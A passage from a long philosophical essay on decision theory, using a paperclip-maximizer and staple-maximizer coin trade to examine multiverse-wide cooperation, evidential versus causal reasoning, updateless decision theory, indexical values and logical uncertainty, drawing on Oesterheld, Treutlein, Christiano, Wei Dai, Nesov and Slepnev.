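Now suppose the coin is an ordinary one, in a single small world that contains only the two maximizers. After heads, there is no tails branch. If the paperclip maximizer hands over the universe, there will be no paperclips, and if it keeps the universe, there will be 10. Handing over may be strong evidence that the staple maximizer would have done the same after tails, but it produces no paperclips anywhere. The paperclip maximizer therefore keeps the universe, just as an updateful evidential agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

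The right choice therefore depends on whether the many-worlds interpretation is true, which the agent can't check by looking around. According to Oesterheld, tentative polls suggest that between 10 and 50 percent of physicists accept it. Suppose the winner gives it a probability of m after seeing heads, counts paperclips in proportion to the weight of their branch, and regards the two choices as perfectly correlated. With the modest payoffs, giving gains ½ × 20 − ½ × 10 = 5 paperclips if the interpretation is true and loses 10 if it is false, so the winner should give only if m is above two thirds. With the original payoffs, a probability of about one in five billion is enough.

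### A universe large enough to reverse the roles elsewhere

The case for giving can return even without quantum branches. If the universe is large enough, many other pairs of maximizers have tossed ordinary coins in it, and about half of those coins landed tails. Oesterheld counts an infinite universe as a kind of multiverse for this reason, and quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that the simplest and most popular model was spatially infinite.

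But the winner's choice is then also evidence about other paperclip maximizers that have won. If it hands over its universe, some of them probably do too, and each one that does so costs it 10 paperclips. Suppose there are a million distant winners of each kind. Let s be the amount by which giving raises the probability that a distant paperclip maximizer gives, and let d be the same amount for a distant staple maximizer. Giving is better when

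1,000,000 × d × 20 > 10 + 1,000,000 × s × 10.

If the correlations s and d are both 0.001, the agent gains 20,000 paperclips by giving and loses 10,010, so it gives. If d is 0.0004 instead, it gains 8,000 by giving and still loses 10,010, so it keeps. The outcome in its own universe hardly affects these totals because there are so many other universes. The agent should therefore give if d is more than about half of s. It would make the same decisions if both correlations were ten times weaker.

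This makes weak correlations less of a problem than they seem. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents have no correlation with us on this question. If a billion others remain, and our cooperation makes each of them 1 percent more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. However, adding more agents of both kinds doesn't help if the winner's choice is much better evidence about agents that share its goal than about agents that don't.

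The winner also has to care about paperclips in other branches, because an agent that cares only about its own branch has no reason to take part. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that did some of the early work on the idea, lists concern for what happens elsewhere in the multiverse as a requirement.

### Bargaining without meeting

Treutlein models this kind of cooperation as bargaining under incomplete information, where agents don't know exactly who the others are or what they can do. The agents never make offers, but they have to converge on one of many possible compromises. A solution that follows from plausible principles may stand out to all of them.

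Each agent in the model has a type, which combines its values with its circumstances. "A paperclip maximizer that has won" is one type. If there are n agents, the expected utility of an agent of type t is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

The sum is over all types t′, including t itself. Here u(t′, t) is how much the actions of an agent of type t′ contribute to what type t values, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t, given its own type, assigns to another agent being of type t′. The formula assumes that contributions from different universes add up, and that an agent's type matters but not which universe it is in.

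When n is large, the agent can neglect the first term, which is what it does for itself. A deal is then good for an agent of type t if the gains from other types outweigh the losses from other agents of type t, with both weighted by how common the agent believes each type is. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can also account for doubts about whether the others reason similarly enough.

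The gains can fall quickly if each agent thinks most others share its goal. Suppose there are two goals, everyone has equal resources, and the value of spending on a goal grows with the square root of the amount, as in the earlier example of a winner with 100 units. The best even-handed deal then gives these results.

| Probability that another agent has the other goal | Share of resources each agent gives away | Gain over no deal |
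|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease" because each agent expects fewer partners and each partner gives less. If value grows with the logarithm of resources instead, the gains shrink more slowly.

He also adapts an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn to show that such cooperation is coherent. In a *dependency equilibrium*, the agents share beliefs about how their actions are correlated, and each agent takes the action that is best given what that action is evidence of. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. More generally, Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it improves on everyone pursuing their own goals separately and leaves no one worse off.

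In the coin trade, both winners can therefore rationally give if they believe their choices match, and both can rationally keep if they believe their choices are independent. The theorem doesn't establish which belief is correct, so the winners need other evidence about how they reason.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

Suppose each winner of a coin trade values a unit of the other agent's good half as much as a unit of its own, and can make either 10 units of its own good or 15 of the other's. The 15 units are worth only 7.5 of its own to the winner, so it keeps its universe. Each agent ends up with 10 units of its own good from the branch it won, when a swap would have given it 15 from the other branch. Both agents are willing to help each other, but they miss this gain because each favours its own goal.

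An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Treutlein shows that to reach such an outcome, all the cooperators must maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. If both winners in the example count paperclips and staples equally, they both give. But they would also reach a Pareto optimal outcome if both counted a paperclip as worth a thousand staples, which would be very bad for the staple maximizer. The agents therefore need to share weights that everyone has reason to accept.

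One way to choose the weights is to *normalize* the utility functions, which means putting them on a common scale before adding them. An agent might set the worst possible outcome for each goal at 0 and the best at 1, or scale the functions so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld rejected the first method but considered the second a promising subject for research. Treutlein argues against fixing the compromise by normalization, including the second method, because it can leave an agent worse off than having no compromise.

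This can happen with a lopsided quantum coin whose heads branch has nine tenths of the weight and whose tails branch has one tenth, with the modest payoffs in each. Without a deal, the paperclip maximizer gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 weighted paperclips and the staple maximizer gets 0.1 × 10 = 1 weighted staple. Paperclips could range from 0 to 11 and staples from 0 to 19. If both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an agent that maximizes their sum makes staples in the heads branch and paperclips in the tails branch. The staple maximizer then gets 18 but the paperclip maximizer gets only 2, so the paperclip maximizer has no reason to take part. Scaling the two functions to vary equally across the four combinations of giving and keeping leads to the same swap.

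Treutlein would instead choose a compromise by a rule from bargaining theory, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which starts from what each agent would have without a deal. In the lopsided case, the staple maximizer could devote its whole universe to paperclips while the paperclip maximizer devotes a share x of its own to staples. This would produce 11 − 9x weighted paperclips and 18x weighted staples, so both agents gain if x is between about 6 and 22 percent.

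### Whether agents with different goals are alike enough

A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer have different goals, and in the lopsided case they also have to take different actions, so it isn't obvious that one agent's decision is much evidence about the other's.

Oesterheld answers that if an agent does something only for a particular reason, its act is no evidence about agents that don't share that reason. A paperclip maximizer that hands over its universe because of a programming quirk learns nothing about staple maximizers, but if it does so because the argument from correlation persuaded it, it learns something about other agents that consider the same argument. An agent can follow evidential decision theory whatever its goal, so Oesterheld expects some of those agents to have different goals.

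An agent can't easily exploit the correlation. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate unless their name is Dennis. The other players have no reason to make an exception for him. If they reason as he does, each makes an exception for herself, and nobody cooperates.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks that agents with different goals can't be correlated at all, but it is less helpful for showing that the ratio of d to s is high enough. A winning paperclip maximizer has more in common with other winning paperclip maximizers than with staple maximizers, so s is probably larger than d. With the original payoffs, the agent should give even if d is a tiny fraction of s. The modest payoffs require d to be at least half of s, and Oesterheld acknowledges that it is difficult to identify general principles for how decisions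 in different situations correlate.

The correlation could even be negative, so that giving would be evidence that the other side keeps. Oesterheld finds this implausible, because someone who learns that one randomly chosen agent cooperates should normally raise her estimate of how many others do. He also points out that negative correlation is mathematically limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B of C, then A and C always do the same. With n agents who each either cooperate or don't, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but never below −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero in a large group.

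However, this limit allows the worst case for the coin trade, in which all the paperclip maximizers act alike and an equal number of staple maximizers always do the opposite. The average covariance is then exactly at the lower limit. If the paperclip maximizers gave, every staple maximizer would keep, and there would be no paperclips anywhere. There is no evidence that the two kinds of agent are related in this way, but only an argument about how they reason could justify dismissing the possibility.

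### When knowing too much breaks the link

An agent's choice can also stop being evidence about a partner's choice once the agent learns what the partner does. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game for twenty similar players. Cooperating adds $2 to each other player's winnings, and defecting adds $5 to one's own. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

A player writes "cooperate" on her card and takes it to the post office. The postal worker, who predicts replies almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice no longer gives her significant evidence about the others, so she changes her answer and gains $5. She would also do better to defect if he told her that everyone else would cooperate. If he tells every player what the others will do, almost everyone defects.

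Reading a partner's program can therefore help some agents trade and prevent others from trading. FairBot cooperates because of what it proves about its opponent. But if an updateful evidential agent has proved that the staple maximizer will give, it keeps the universe, because its own choice is no longer evidence about its partner's. It will trade only if it is uncertain what its partner will choose and thinks its own choice is evidence about that. For this reason, some advocates of evidential reasoning recommend committing to cooperate early, before learning much about distant agents.

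### Evidence without influence

A causal decision theorist keeps the universe even if the tails branch exists, because handing it over means 10 fewer paperclips here and changes nothing in the other branch, whatever the staple maximizer does there. On this view, an agent that gives up paperclips to get good news about another branch mistakes evidence of a good outcome for a way to cause it.

Medical examples make the complaint persuasive. In one from Yudkowsky, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't chew. Someone who refuses gum because chewing would be evidence that she has the gene makes herself more likely to die.

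Oesterheld replies that the gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, whereas two similar agents reach the same decision because they go through the same reasoning. He also doubts that evidential decision theory implies that someone who knows about the study should refuse gum. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. If she decides by thinking about the study, her decision may not be evidence about whether she has the gene.

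The evidential view is most convincing when the agents are exact copies. If twenty deterministic copies play the game with $2 and $5 in identical circumstances, they must all make the same choice, so they get either $38 each or $5 each. A copy that considers defecting while the others cooperate is considering an impossible outcome. Two maximizers with different goals are not exact copies, so the argument supports the coin trade only to the extent that they reason the same way.

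No experiment can settle the dispute. If someone cooperates with her copy and wins, a causal theorist can say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she would have won more by defecting. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem and about 20 percent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

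Causal decision theorists can still accept a more limited trade between quantum branches. Before the branches split, an agent can make a binding commitment that its partner will see, and this affects what happens in both branches. Oesterheld notes that such commitments don't extend to agents elsewhere who had no such contact with the agent making them.

### If every branch happens anyway

Another difficulty is that, under the many-worlds interpretation, it may seem that no choice can change the total number of paperclips across all the branches. The winner gives in some branches and keeps in others, but the laws that govern the branching are deterministic, so the total follows from how the universe began.

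This objection's point about determinism applies equally to a single deterministic world. A person's decision to wear a seat belt also follows from earlier conditions there, but she would be wrong to conclude that she needn't bother, because her deliberation is part of how those conditions lead to the result. An agent in a branching universe is in the same position. It can't change the total from one number to another, but the total may be higher if agents like it decide to give, and it doesn't yet know what they decide.

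An agent's decision still matters even though it decides differently in some branches, because branches have weights. Suppose an agent with good reasons to give does so in branches with 99.9 percent of the weight, and keeps only where a stray particle disturbs its hardware. An agent with good reasons to keep does the reverse. Both choices occur in both cases, but the weighted number of paperclips is very different.

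The objection is much stronger against *modal realism*, the view that every possible world exists in the same way as ours. Oesterheld concedes that no action seems better than another if everything happens in some world whatever we do. An agent could reply by giving some worlds more weight than others, but it would need a reason for the weights. In the many-worlds interpretation, branches already have weights, and the interpretation doesn't imply that everything conceivable happens.

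An infinite universe causes a similar problem without branching. If infinitely many pairs toss coins, there are infinitely many paperclips whether the winners give or keep, so comparing totals can't favour either policy. Comparing averages can still favour giving, because with the modest payoffs there are 5 paperclips per toss if all the winners keep and 10 if they all give. But how to compare infinite outcomes in general is controversial, and the problem affects ordinary actions in an infinite universe too.

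### Learning that one is powerful

An updateful cooperator gives because it expects agents in comparable positions to give too. If it learns that its position is unusual, it may have less reason to cooperate, or none.

Oesterheld imagines a long line of similar players. Each can either give the next player $5 or take $2 for herself. If nobody knows her place in the line, each should give, because she probably has a predecessor who reasons as she does. If the players know their places, the first takes the $2 because she has no predecessor to give her anything. The second can work this out and does the same, as does each player after her. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a civilization that meets a far weaker one. The stronger civilization has reason to spare the weaker one if even stronger civilizations may have to decide whether to spare it in turn, but it loses that reason if it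 learns that it is the strongest of all.

More often, the news changes the terms of a deal. In another of his examples, two agents will each control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but they don't yet know which flavor. The first likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite taste. Each will be able to give itself one unit of cake or give the other 1.2 units.

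If the two agents agree beforehand to maximize the plain sum of their utilities, all the cake goes to whichever agent likes it more. If the machine then makes vanilla, the first agent gets nothing, although it could have had one unit of utility by maximizing only its own. Oesterheld suggests that counting the first agent's utility double would then look more natural. Each agent would send its cake to the other, and both would gain. But if the two flavours were equally likely beforehand, each agent's expected utility would be 2.2 if they kept the original weights, 1.8 if they adjusted the weights after learning the flavour, and 1.5 if they made no compromise.

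In the lopsided coin case, the agents learn which of them has more power. Suppose neither maximizer knows at first which of them will control the branch with nine tenths of the weight. A full swap gives the stronger agent 2 of its own good and the weaker one 18, so each can expect 10, compared with 5 if they don't trade. Once the stronger agent learns its position, a full swap would reduce its total from 9 to 2. If it is updateful, it will give up at most 22 percent of its universe, which leaves it with 9 and the weaker agent with 4. If both agents know they will bargain this way, each can expect at most 6.5 before learning which of them is stronger.

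Oesterheld doubts that such news would often change the terms much, since an agent would have to know a great deal about the multiverse to learn how its prospects compare with everyone else's. He still thinks the information could be harmful, and recommends that cooperators become updateless before they learn it.

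## Whether learning one's branch changes what one cares about

The winner of the coin trade welcomes the swap before the toss and rejects it after seeing heads. The winner may have reasoned correctly both times but come to want something different. If the reversal is instead a mistake, the winner's reasoning should contain a faulty step.

### Two paperclip maximizers

With the modest payoffs, the winner can fill its universe with either 10 of its own good or 20 of the other agent's. Suppose the staple maximizer predicts perfectly and hands over its universe only if the paperclip maximizer would do the same. Let H be the number of paperclips if the coin lands heads, and T the number if it lands tails. For the paperclip maximizer, a policy of handing over gives H = 0 and T = 20, and a policy of keeping gives H = 10 and T = 0.

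A *fixed-weight* agent always maximizes ½H + ½T, even after seeing heads. An *own-branch* agent maximizes the same sum before the toss, but gives the other branch no weight once it learns which branch it is in.

| Agent | When | What it maximizes | Handing over | Keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed-weight | before the toss | ½H + ½T | 10 | 5 |
| fixed-weight | after heads | ½H + ½T | 10 | 5 |
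| own-branch | before the toss | ½H + ½T | 10 | 5 |
| own-branch | after heads | H | 0 | 10 |

When the fixed-weight agent sees heads, it learns which part of its policy to carry out, but its goal doesn't change, so it has no conflict. The own-branch agent reverses its preference when it sees heads, and beforehand it would have prevented this if it could.

People whose preferences shift over time have a conflict of the same form. Abramdemski and JoshuaFox compare it to hyperbolic discounting, a model in which a reward's value is proportional to its size divided by the wait. Someone who discounts this way and is offered $100 in 52 weeks or $200 in 53 weeks values them at 1.92 and 3.77, so she plans to wait for the $200. When the $100 is half a week away, she values it at 200 and the $200 at about 133, so she takes the $100, even though her arithmetic was correct both times.

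The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* warns that some preferences can lead to a series of decisions that serve a person's ongoing concerns very badly. This seems true of the discounter, who may well wish a week later that she had waited. The own-branch winner is different because, after seeing heads, it never wishes it had handed over the universe. If the discounter's choice looks foolish because she later regrets it, the winner's choice doesn't look foolish in the same way.

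### A change of belief or a change of values

One can argue that the own-branch agent's values did not change. It wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist, and then it learned that the tails branch does not exist. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by values, so when the weight on tails falls from ½ to 0, either the probability or the value could have changed, and the agent makes the same choices in both cases.

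The researcher Paul Christiano tries to separate learning one's branch from changing what one cares about, using a case about copying. Suppose someone duplicates him at seven o'clock and sends the copies to two cities, and at eight a bell rings in only one of them. Until then, neither copy knows which city it is in, and neither minds which of them stubs a toe. But a copy that hears the bell would much rather the other one stubbed a toe. It has learned nothing new about the world as a whole, since it already knew there were two copies and one would hear a bell.

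Christiano knew before the duplication that there would be two copies, and he cared about both. He thinks he became more parochial at some point between the copying and the bell. This is his reply to the natural response that each copy cared all along about "me" and was only unsure who that was. Someone could still insist that there was always a fact about which copy he would become, but he finds this unpersuasive and thinks the remaining disagreement is about words.

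The example works best for selfish agents. Christiano says that an altruist who thinks either copy would spend money equally well is still willing, after the bell, to give up $1 so that the other copy gets $2. The paperclip maximizer resembles the altruist because it doesn't care who makes the paperclips. With an ordinary coin, it disregards the tails branch because that branch never happened. Christiano treats whether to keep caring about worlds that could have been as a separate question, on which minds can differ no matter how rational they are.

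I think the copying case shows that learning where one is *can* change what one cares about, but not that it does so for the paperclip maximizer. If the maximizer's goal is paperclips that exist, it is simplest to say that it learned something. The fixed-weight agent then has the stranger goal, since after heads it has no paperclips but is satisfied because there would have been 20 after tails. The own-branch agent has not reasoned badly, whether we say that it learned something or that what it cares about changed.

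### A compromise among possible later selves

Christiano also imagines a creature whose goals change completely every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy. It isn't irrational for the creature to pursue joy on Tuesday, and it has no special reason to return to Monday's projects, though on Monday it would have prevented the change if it could. Christiano thinks that someone who sees an empty box in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's Problem is in a similar position. On seeing it, she stops caring about her possible selves who saw a full one. Unlike the creature's change, hers is caused by information, so she could have avoided it by closing her eyes.

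An agent facing a coin toss has a better reason to preserve its values than the creature has on Monday. Before the toss, the own-branch agent maximizes ½H + ½T, an even mixture of the H it will maximize after heads and the T it will maximize after tails. Christiano argues that if an agent's values are about to turn into either A or B at random, it is worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of A and B instead. The mixture is a compromise that lets the possible later selves make trades that benefit them all. The agent facing a coin toss can get this mixture just by keeping its current values, whereas the creature would not get such a mixture by remaining devoted to art.

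One critic says that if a later self really is a different agent, fixing its values is like brainwashing it. The comparison seems weaker for a coin toss, because an even mixture of the two later selves' values doesn't favour either one.

Another commenter doubts that the later selves need fixed values to trade. The commenter argues that if they follow evidential decision theory, they are probably similar enough to secure any mutually beneficial trade through correlated choices. An example from Wei Dai helps show how far this argument extends. Someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist wants the chosen copy to choose the 2 units for the other copy, but if the chosen copy is also an egoist, it will take the 1 unit.

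Suppose instead that both copies get this choice. If they reason alike, each gets 2 units if both give and 1 if both take, so even selfish copies that follow evidential decision theory will give. Fixing their values beforehand makes no difference. But in Wei Dai's version only one copy has a choice, so its decision can't correlate with a decision by the other. If it gives, it loses 1 unit and gets nothing back.

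The commenter concludes that mutually beneficial trades are only a small part of what an agent gains by preserving its values. More of the benefit comes from one-way transfers, in which selves with good opportunities to help give to selves who are easy to help. The earlier self decides how to weigh one later self's loss against another's gain, and some later selves predictably lose.

In the paperclip maximizer's coin trade, the self that sees heads gives up 10 paperclips so that the self that sees tails can have 20, and the self that sees tails controls nothing it could give in return. Both would have accepted the trade before knowing which self they would be. But the self that sees heads gains nothing from it, so correlated choices between the two selves can't replace fixed weights here.

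### Values about "me, here"

Some values depend on who or where the agent is, such as a concern for "my own pleasure" or for "paperclips in my branch". Philosophers call such values *indexical* or *self-locating*. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, describes three ways to build an agent that has or imitates them:

1. The agent values only what it perceives.
2. The agent values what happens to one individual, whom its utility function describes in detail from the start.
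3. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The narrowing agent in the third design closely resembles the own-branch paperclip maximizer. Wei Dai says that the narrowing agent and the agent that values only its perceptions both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and that neither is reflectively consistent. The agent with the built-in description is consistent, but he doesn't think its design fits people, because they aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

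A commenter replies that a brain doesn't need a description of the person it belongs to, because it can point to that person directly. A memory address in a computer works the same way, picking out the right data as long as it stays on the same machine. This explains how people can be selfish without a built-in description, but it doesn't remove the conflict between copies, because the same pointer picks out a different person in each copy.

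Updateless decision theory rules out self-locating, or indexical, values through the form of its utility function. In the formula given earlier, U(E) depends on a whole course of events, E. It can depend on the number of paperclips in E, or on the pleasures of a person described in E, but not on the fact that the agent is *here*. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai says that updateless theory "solves" the problem of indexical values only by implicitly assuming that the agent has none. People seem to have them, and he lists what to do about this among the major open problems.

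The problem also affects the argument that agents would rewrite themselves to become updateless. An own-branch agent that has seen heads and wants to stop its values from shifting can either freeze its present values and maximize H from then on, or rewind them to ½H + ½T. Rewinding would lead it to hand over the universe and lose 10 paperclips, so by its present values it should freeze them. If there is another toss on Saturday for control of a second universe, the frozen agent can still join a deal about it, because it cares about both ways that toss could go. But its desire for consistency doesn't give it a reason to hand over the universe it has already won.

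Wei Dai thinks a person, unlike such a machine, might come to see the narrowing of her concern as a mistake and decide to undo it, but it is hard to say how far back she should go. If she returns to the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish at all, and doesn't care whether Omega's $10,000 would have gone to her or to somebody else. Wei Dai also mentions that she might keep her inconsistent way of deciding because she values not becoming too alien. He says he doesn't know what to conclude.

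### Probability as a measure of care

The fixed-weight agent gives tails a weight of ½ even when it is certain that the coin landed heads, so the weight can't be its current degree of belief. One proposal is that the weight measures how much the agent cares about the tails branch.

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers four accounts of the weights people assign to possible worlds. If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If all the worlds are real, the weights could be a person's beliefs about which one they are in. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much the person cares about each. Wei Dai leans toward the last account. The starting weights seem arbitrary on every account, and he thinks arbitrariness is easier to accept in what people care about than in what they believe before seeing any evidence. *Terminal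 and Instrumental Beliefs* gives the example of a coin with a 90 percent chance of landing heads. Believing this means caring nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. Some philosophers of physics interpret the weights of quantum branches in a similar way.

On this account, it isn't strange for the winner to hand over the universe after heads. Half of its concern was for the tails branch from the beginning, and learning that it is in the heads branch doesn't reduce that concern.

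Probability and value can also be hard to separate in more ordinary decisions. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, discusses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she can choose to get a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get one if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. The odds she should accept depend partly on what she values. She should be indifferent between the two options at p = 1/3 if two chocolates she won't remember are twice as good as one, but at about p = 0.38 if they are no better than one.

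It seems wrong to treat every disagreement about probability as a difference in what people care about. Matolcsi himself says that if someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that Bigfoot was in the next room, he wouldn't accept that the way he'd accept a preference for chocolate over vanilla. *PSA* (2026) objects that probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on preferences. A commenter on Wei Dai's post asks why people who are free to choose how much weight to give each world shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes well.

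Wei Dai replies that people don't care only about such worlds and can't simply decide to. He asks the commenter to imagine a proof that all possible worlds are real. If the commenter still wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets, he already cares about worlds where the tickets lose. This is a good answer to the charge that the account permits wishful thinking, but it doesn't explain why someone who really did care only about such worlds would be making a mistake.

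In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi accepts that the weights a person gives to different worlds are part of their moral outlook. He rejects the suggestion, which he attributes to Scott Garrabrant, that people should care about worlds in proportion to how simple their mathematical laws are. He finds this about as compelling as ranking worlds by how dramatic they are and giving half of the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on.

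Consistency requires the winner's weights to stay the same but doesn't determine what they are, which weakens the case for handing over the universe. With the modest payoffs, the agent hands it over only if its weight on heads is below two thirds, the same threshold as for an agent that has a hint about the result. An agent that has always given heads a weight of 0.9 is as consistent as one that gives it ½, but it would turn down the deal before the toss and keep the universe afterward.

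### A reason to pay, or an explanation

A fixed-weight agent that has seen heads has a reason to hand over the universe, because doing so is best by the values it has now. It doesn't need to defer to an earlier self or keep a promise, so it can accept time-slice rationality, which DiGiovanni relies on in *Against dynamic consistency*.

The own-branch agent can only explain why its earlier self would have bound it, just as the creature on Tuesday can see why it would have wanted on Monday to remain devoted to art. Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective they have when they decide. By that standard, the own-branch agent should keep the universe. Christiano did suggest that the creature might repay its earlier self on Tuesday for help prepared on Monday, if its earlier self could predict whether it would be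 repaid. A commenter pointed out that this would move only an agent that was already updateless or unsure whether it was real or imagined, and Christiano agreed.

Christiano doesn't think reflective consistency gives people much reason to leave the small box behind once they have seen what is in the big one. He is still comfortable using updateless decision theory, because he thinks his altruistic values are roughly stable in the way the fixed-weight agent's are. That is partly because he isn't sure that this world is the real one and the others are imaginary. He doesn't think his concern for his own experiences is similarly stable. Someone with values like his could consistently pay Omega when the $10,000 would have gone to charity and refuse when she would have spent it on herself.

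## Whether a deal can rest on ignorance of a mathematical fact

The fixed-weight paperclip maximizer hands over its universe because it still gives tails the weight that tails had before the toss. With a coin, the obvious time to take the weights from is before the toss, when nobody knew how it would land. There is no such time for a digit of pi, because the digit was never undecided. An agent that is unsure about it just hasn't done enough calculating. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty *logical uncertainty*, and a mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss a *logical coin*.

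### Wei Dai's problem

In Wei Dai's 2012 post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a paperclip maximizer wakes up and hears from Omega that the millionth digit of pi is odd. The payoffs are those of the coin trade, with odd for heads and even for tails, so the paperclip maximizer has won control. It checks the digit on its internal calculator and gets the same answer. A staple maximizer then asks for the universe, arguing that both of them would have wanted to commit to a swap before they knew the digit.

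If the staple maximizer is right, agents should honour deals they would have made if they hadn't known mathematical facts that they do know. Dai asks how far this goes, and what deal an agent would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that had to honour every such deal could owe something to anyone who pointed to a calculation it might not have done.

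If the staple maximizer is wrong, Dai asks whether the paperclip maximizer should also refuse the swap before it knows the digit. Refusing then seems absurd, because the swap looks as good before the calculation as it does before a coin toss. An updateful agent can treat this half of the dilemma like a coin toss, by binding itself only before it knows the digit. The problem is harder for someone who thinks an agent should always act as it would have bound itself to act.

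Dai also considered a practical case in which two people are building an AI together and negotiating over its goals. They could settle on a weighted average of their goals now, although the weights will probably look wrong once they know how capable the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each goal. Or they could program in both sets of goals and let the AI work out the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule. By the staple maximizer's reasoning, they might even have to bargain as if they knew less than they do now.

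### Knowledge that both sides share

Nesov answered that agents in different branches have to set aside only the knowledge they don't share. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails differ only in what they know about how the coin landed. They can set that knowledge aside, arrive at the same policy, and then use it to see which part of the policy to carry out. In Dai's problem, both maximizers can calculate the digit, so they don't need to set it aside. They can then rule out the world where the digit is even. In the remaining world the staple maximizer has nothing to offer, so the other maximizer takes what Nesov called "the whole pie".

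Dai replied by moving the choice earlier. Suppose Omega describes the arrangement before the paperclip maximizer can calculate the digit, and offers to replace it with another AI that will later give up control. By the maximizer's own estimate, accepting gives it a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips, so an agent that would keep control should want to stop being that kind of agent. Nesov first said that the maximizer could put off the decision until it had calculated the digit. But Dai's offer is made before then, and Nesov couldn't justify turning it down.

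Nesov next argued that only a loser can receive the 10^20, and that a winner will offer it only while it doesn't know that it has won. Since learning the digit makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, he saw nothing strange in the prize disappearing. He then withdrew this argument too and wrote that he no longer knew how to make decisions in problems like this one. Dai said he was in a similar state.

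Nesov suggested that an impossible winner and an impossible loser should take part in the decision along with the real pair. Bizarrely, they would know that they are impossible. He compared them to a system of arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, people can reason in such a system without reaching a contradiction. But the impossible pair are less coherent than this comparison suggests, because if the added axiom is that an odd digit is even, anyone who calculates for long enough will reach a contradiction.

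### A bet on the digit

Vladimir Slepnev, who proved the original result about programs that cooperate by proof, argued for paying when the coin is logical. His argument uses counterfactual mugging, which he considered equivalent to Dai's problem.

1. A good way of deciding always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor program to act in one's place.
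3. Suppose an agent has to write a program that will face counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi, and the agent gets the winnings. The agent can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to.
4. The agent has to settle only one thing, which is whether the program pays when Omega asks.
5. Settling this amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
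6. An agent that thinks either result equally likely values the bet at $4,950 and accepts it. It therefore writes a program that pays. By the first step, the agent should also pay if it faces Omega itself, even after calculating the digit.

A week after Dai's post, Slepnev developed the argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). He observed that the request looks to the program like a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4. The argument seems to require an agent to keep caring about impossible worlds forever, in proportion to how likely they once seemed. He found this startling, and had wondered whether the argument showed only that probabilities are a strange way to represent uncertainty about mathematics.

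Nesov objected to the fourth step, arguing that the program doesn't need a flat instruction to pay or refuse because it can calculate the digit and act on the result. A commenter, Tyrrell, pointed out that Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd. "Pay when asked" therefore already covers the case where the digit is odd, and the program has nothing else to decide. Slepnev had briefly thought the objection destroyed his argument, but changed his mind. Nesov accepted Tyrrell's point but still concluded that the program should refuse, because a program that gets the request can infer that the world where Omega pays doesn't exist.

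That inference is correct, but the agent writing the program has already allowed for it. The bet loses $100 in exactly the case where Omega asks for the money, but it is still worth $4,950 to someone who doesn't know the digit. Slepnev's argument therefore shows what program an ignorant agent should write, provided Omega will respond to that program. It gives an agent that already knows the digit a reason to pay only if that agent accepts the first step, which defenders of time-slice rationality reject for ordinary coins too.

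### One digit or many

Slepnev's simpler reason for paying was that about half of all logical coins land each way. Suppose Omega plays with a hundred different digits, half of them even. An agent that always pays hands over $5,000 and receives $500,000, all in the actual world. But Slepnev admitted that counting other encounters was cheating, and Nesov said that dividing many pies at once is a different task from getting all of one particular pie. They agreed that an agent should give in a single encounter only to the extent that nobody can isolate that encounter from others like it. In a large enough universe nobody could, since other pairs would be playing with digits that came out the other way.

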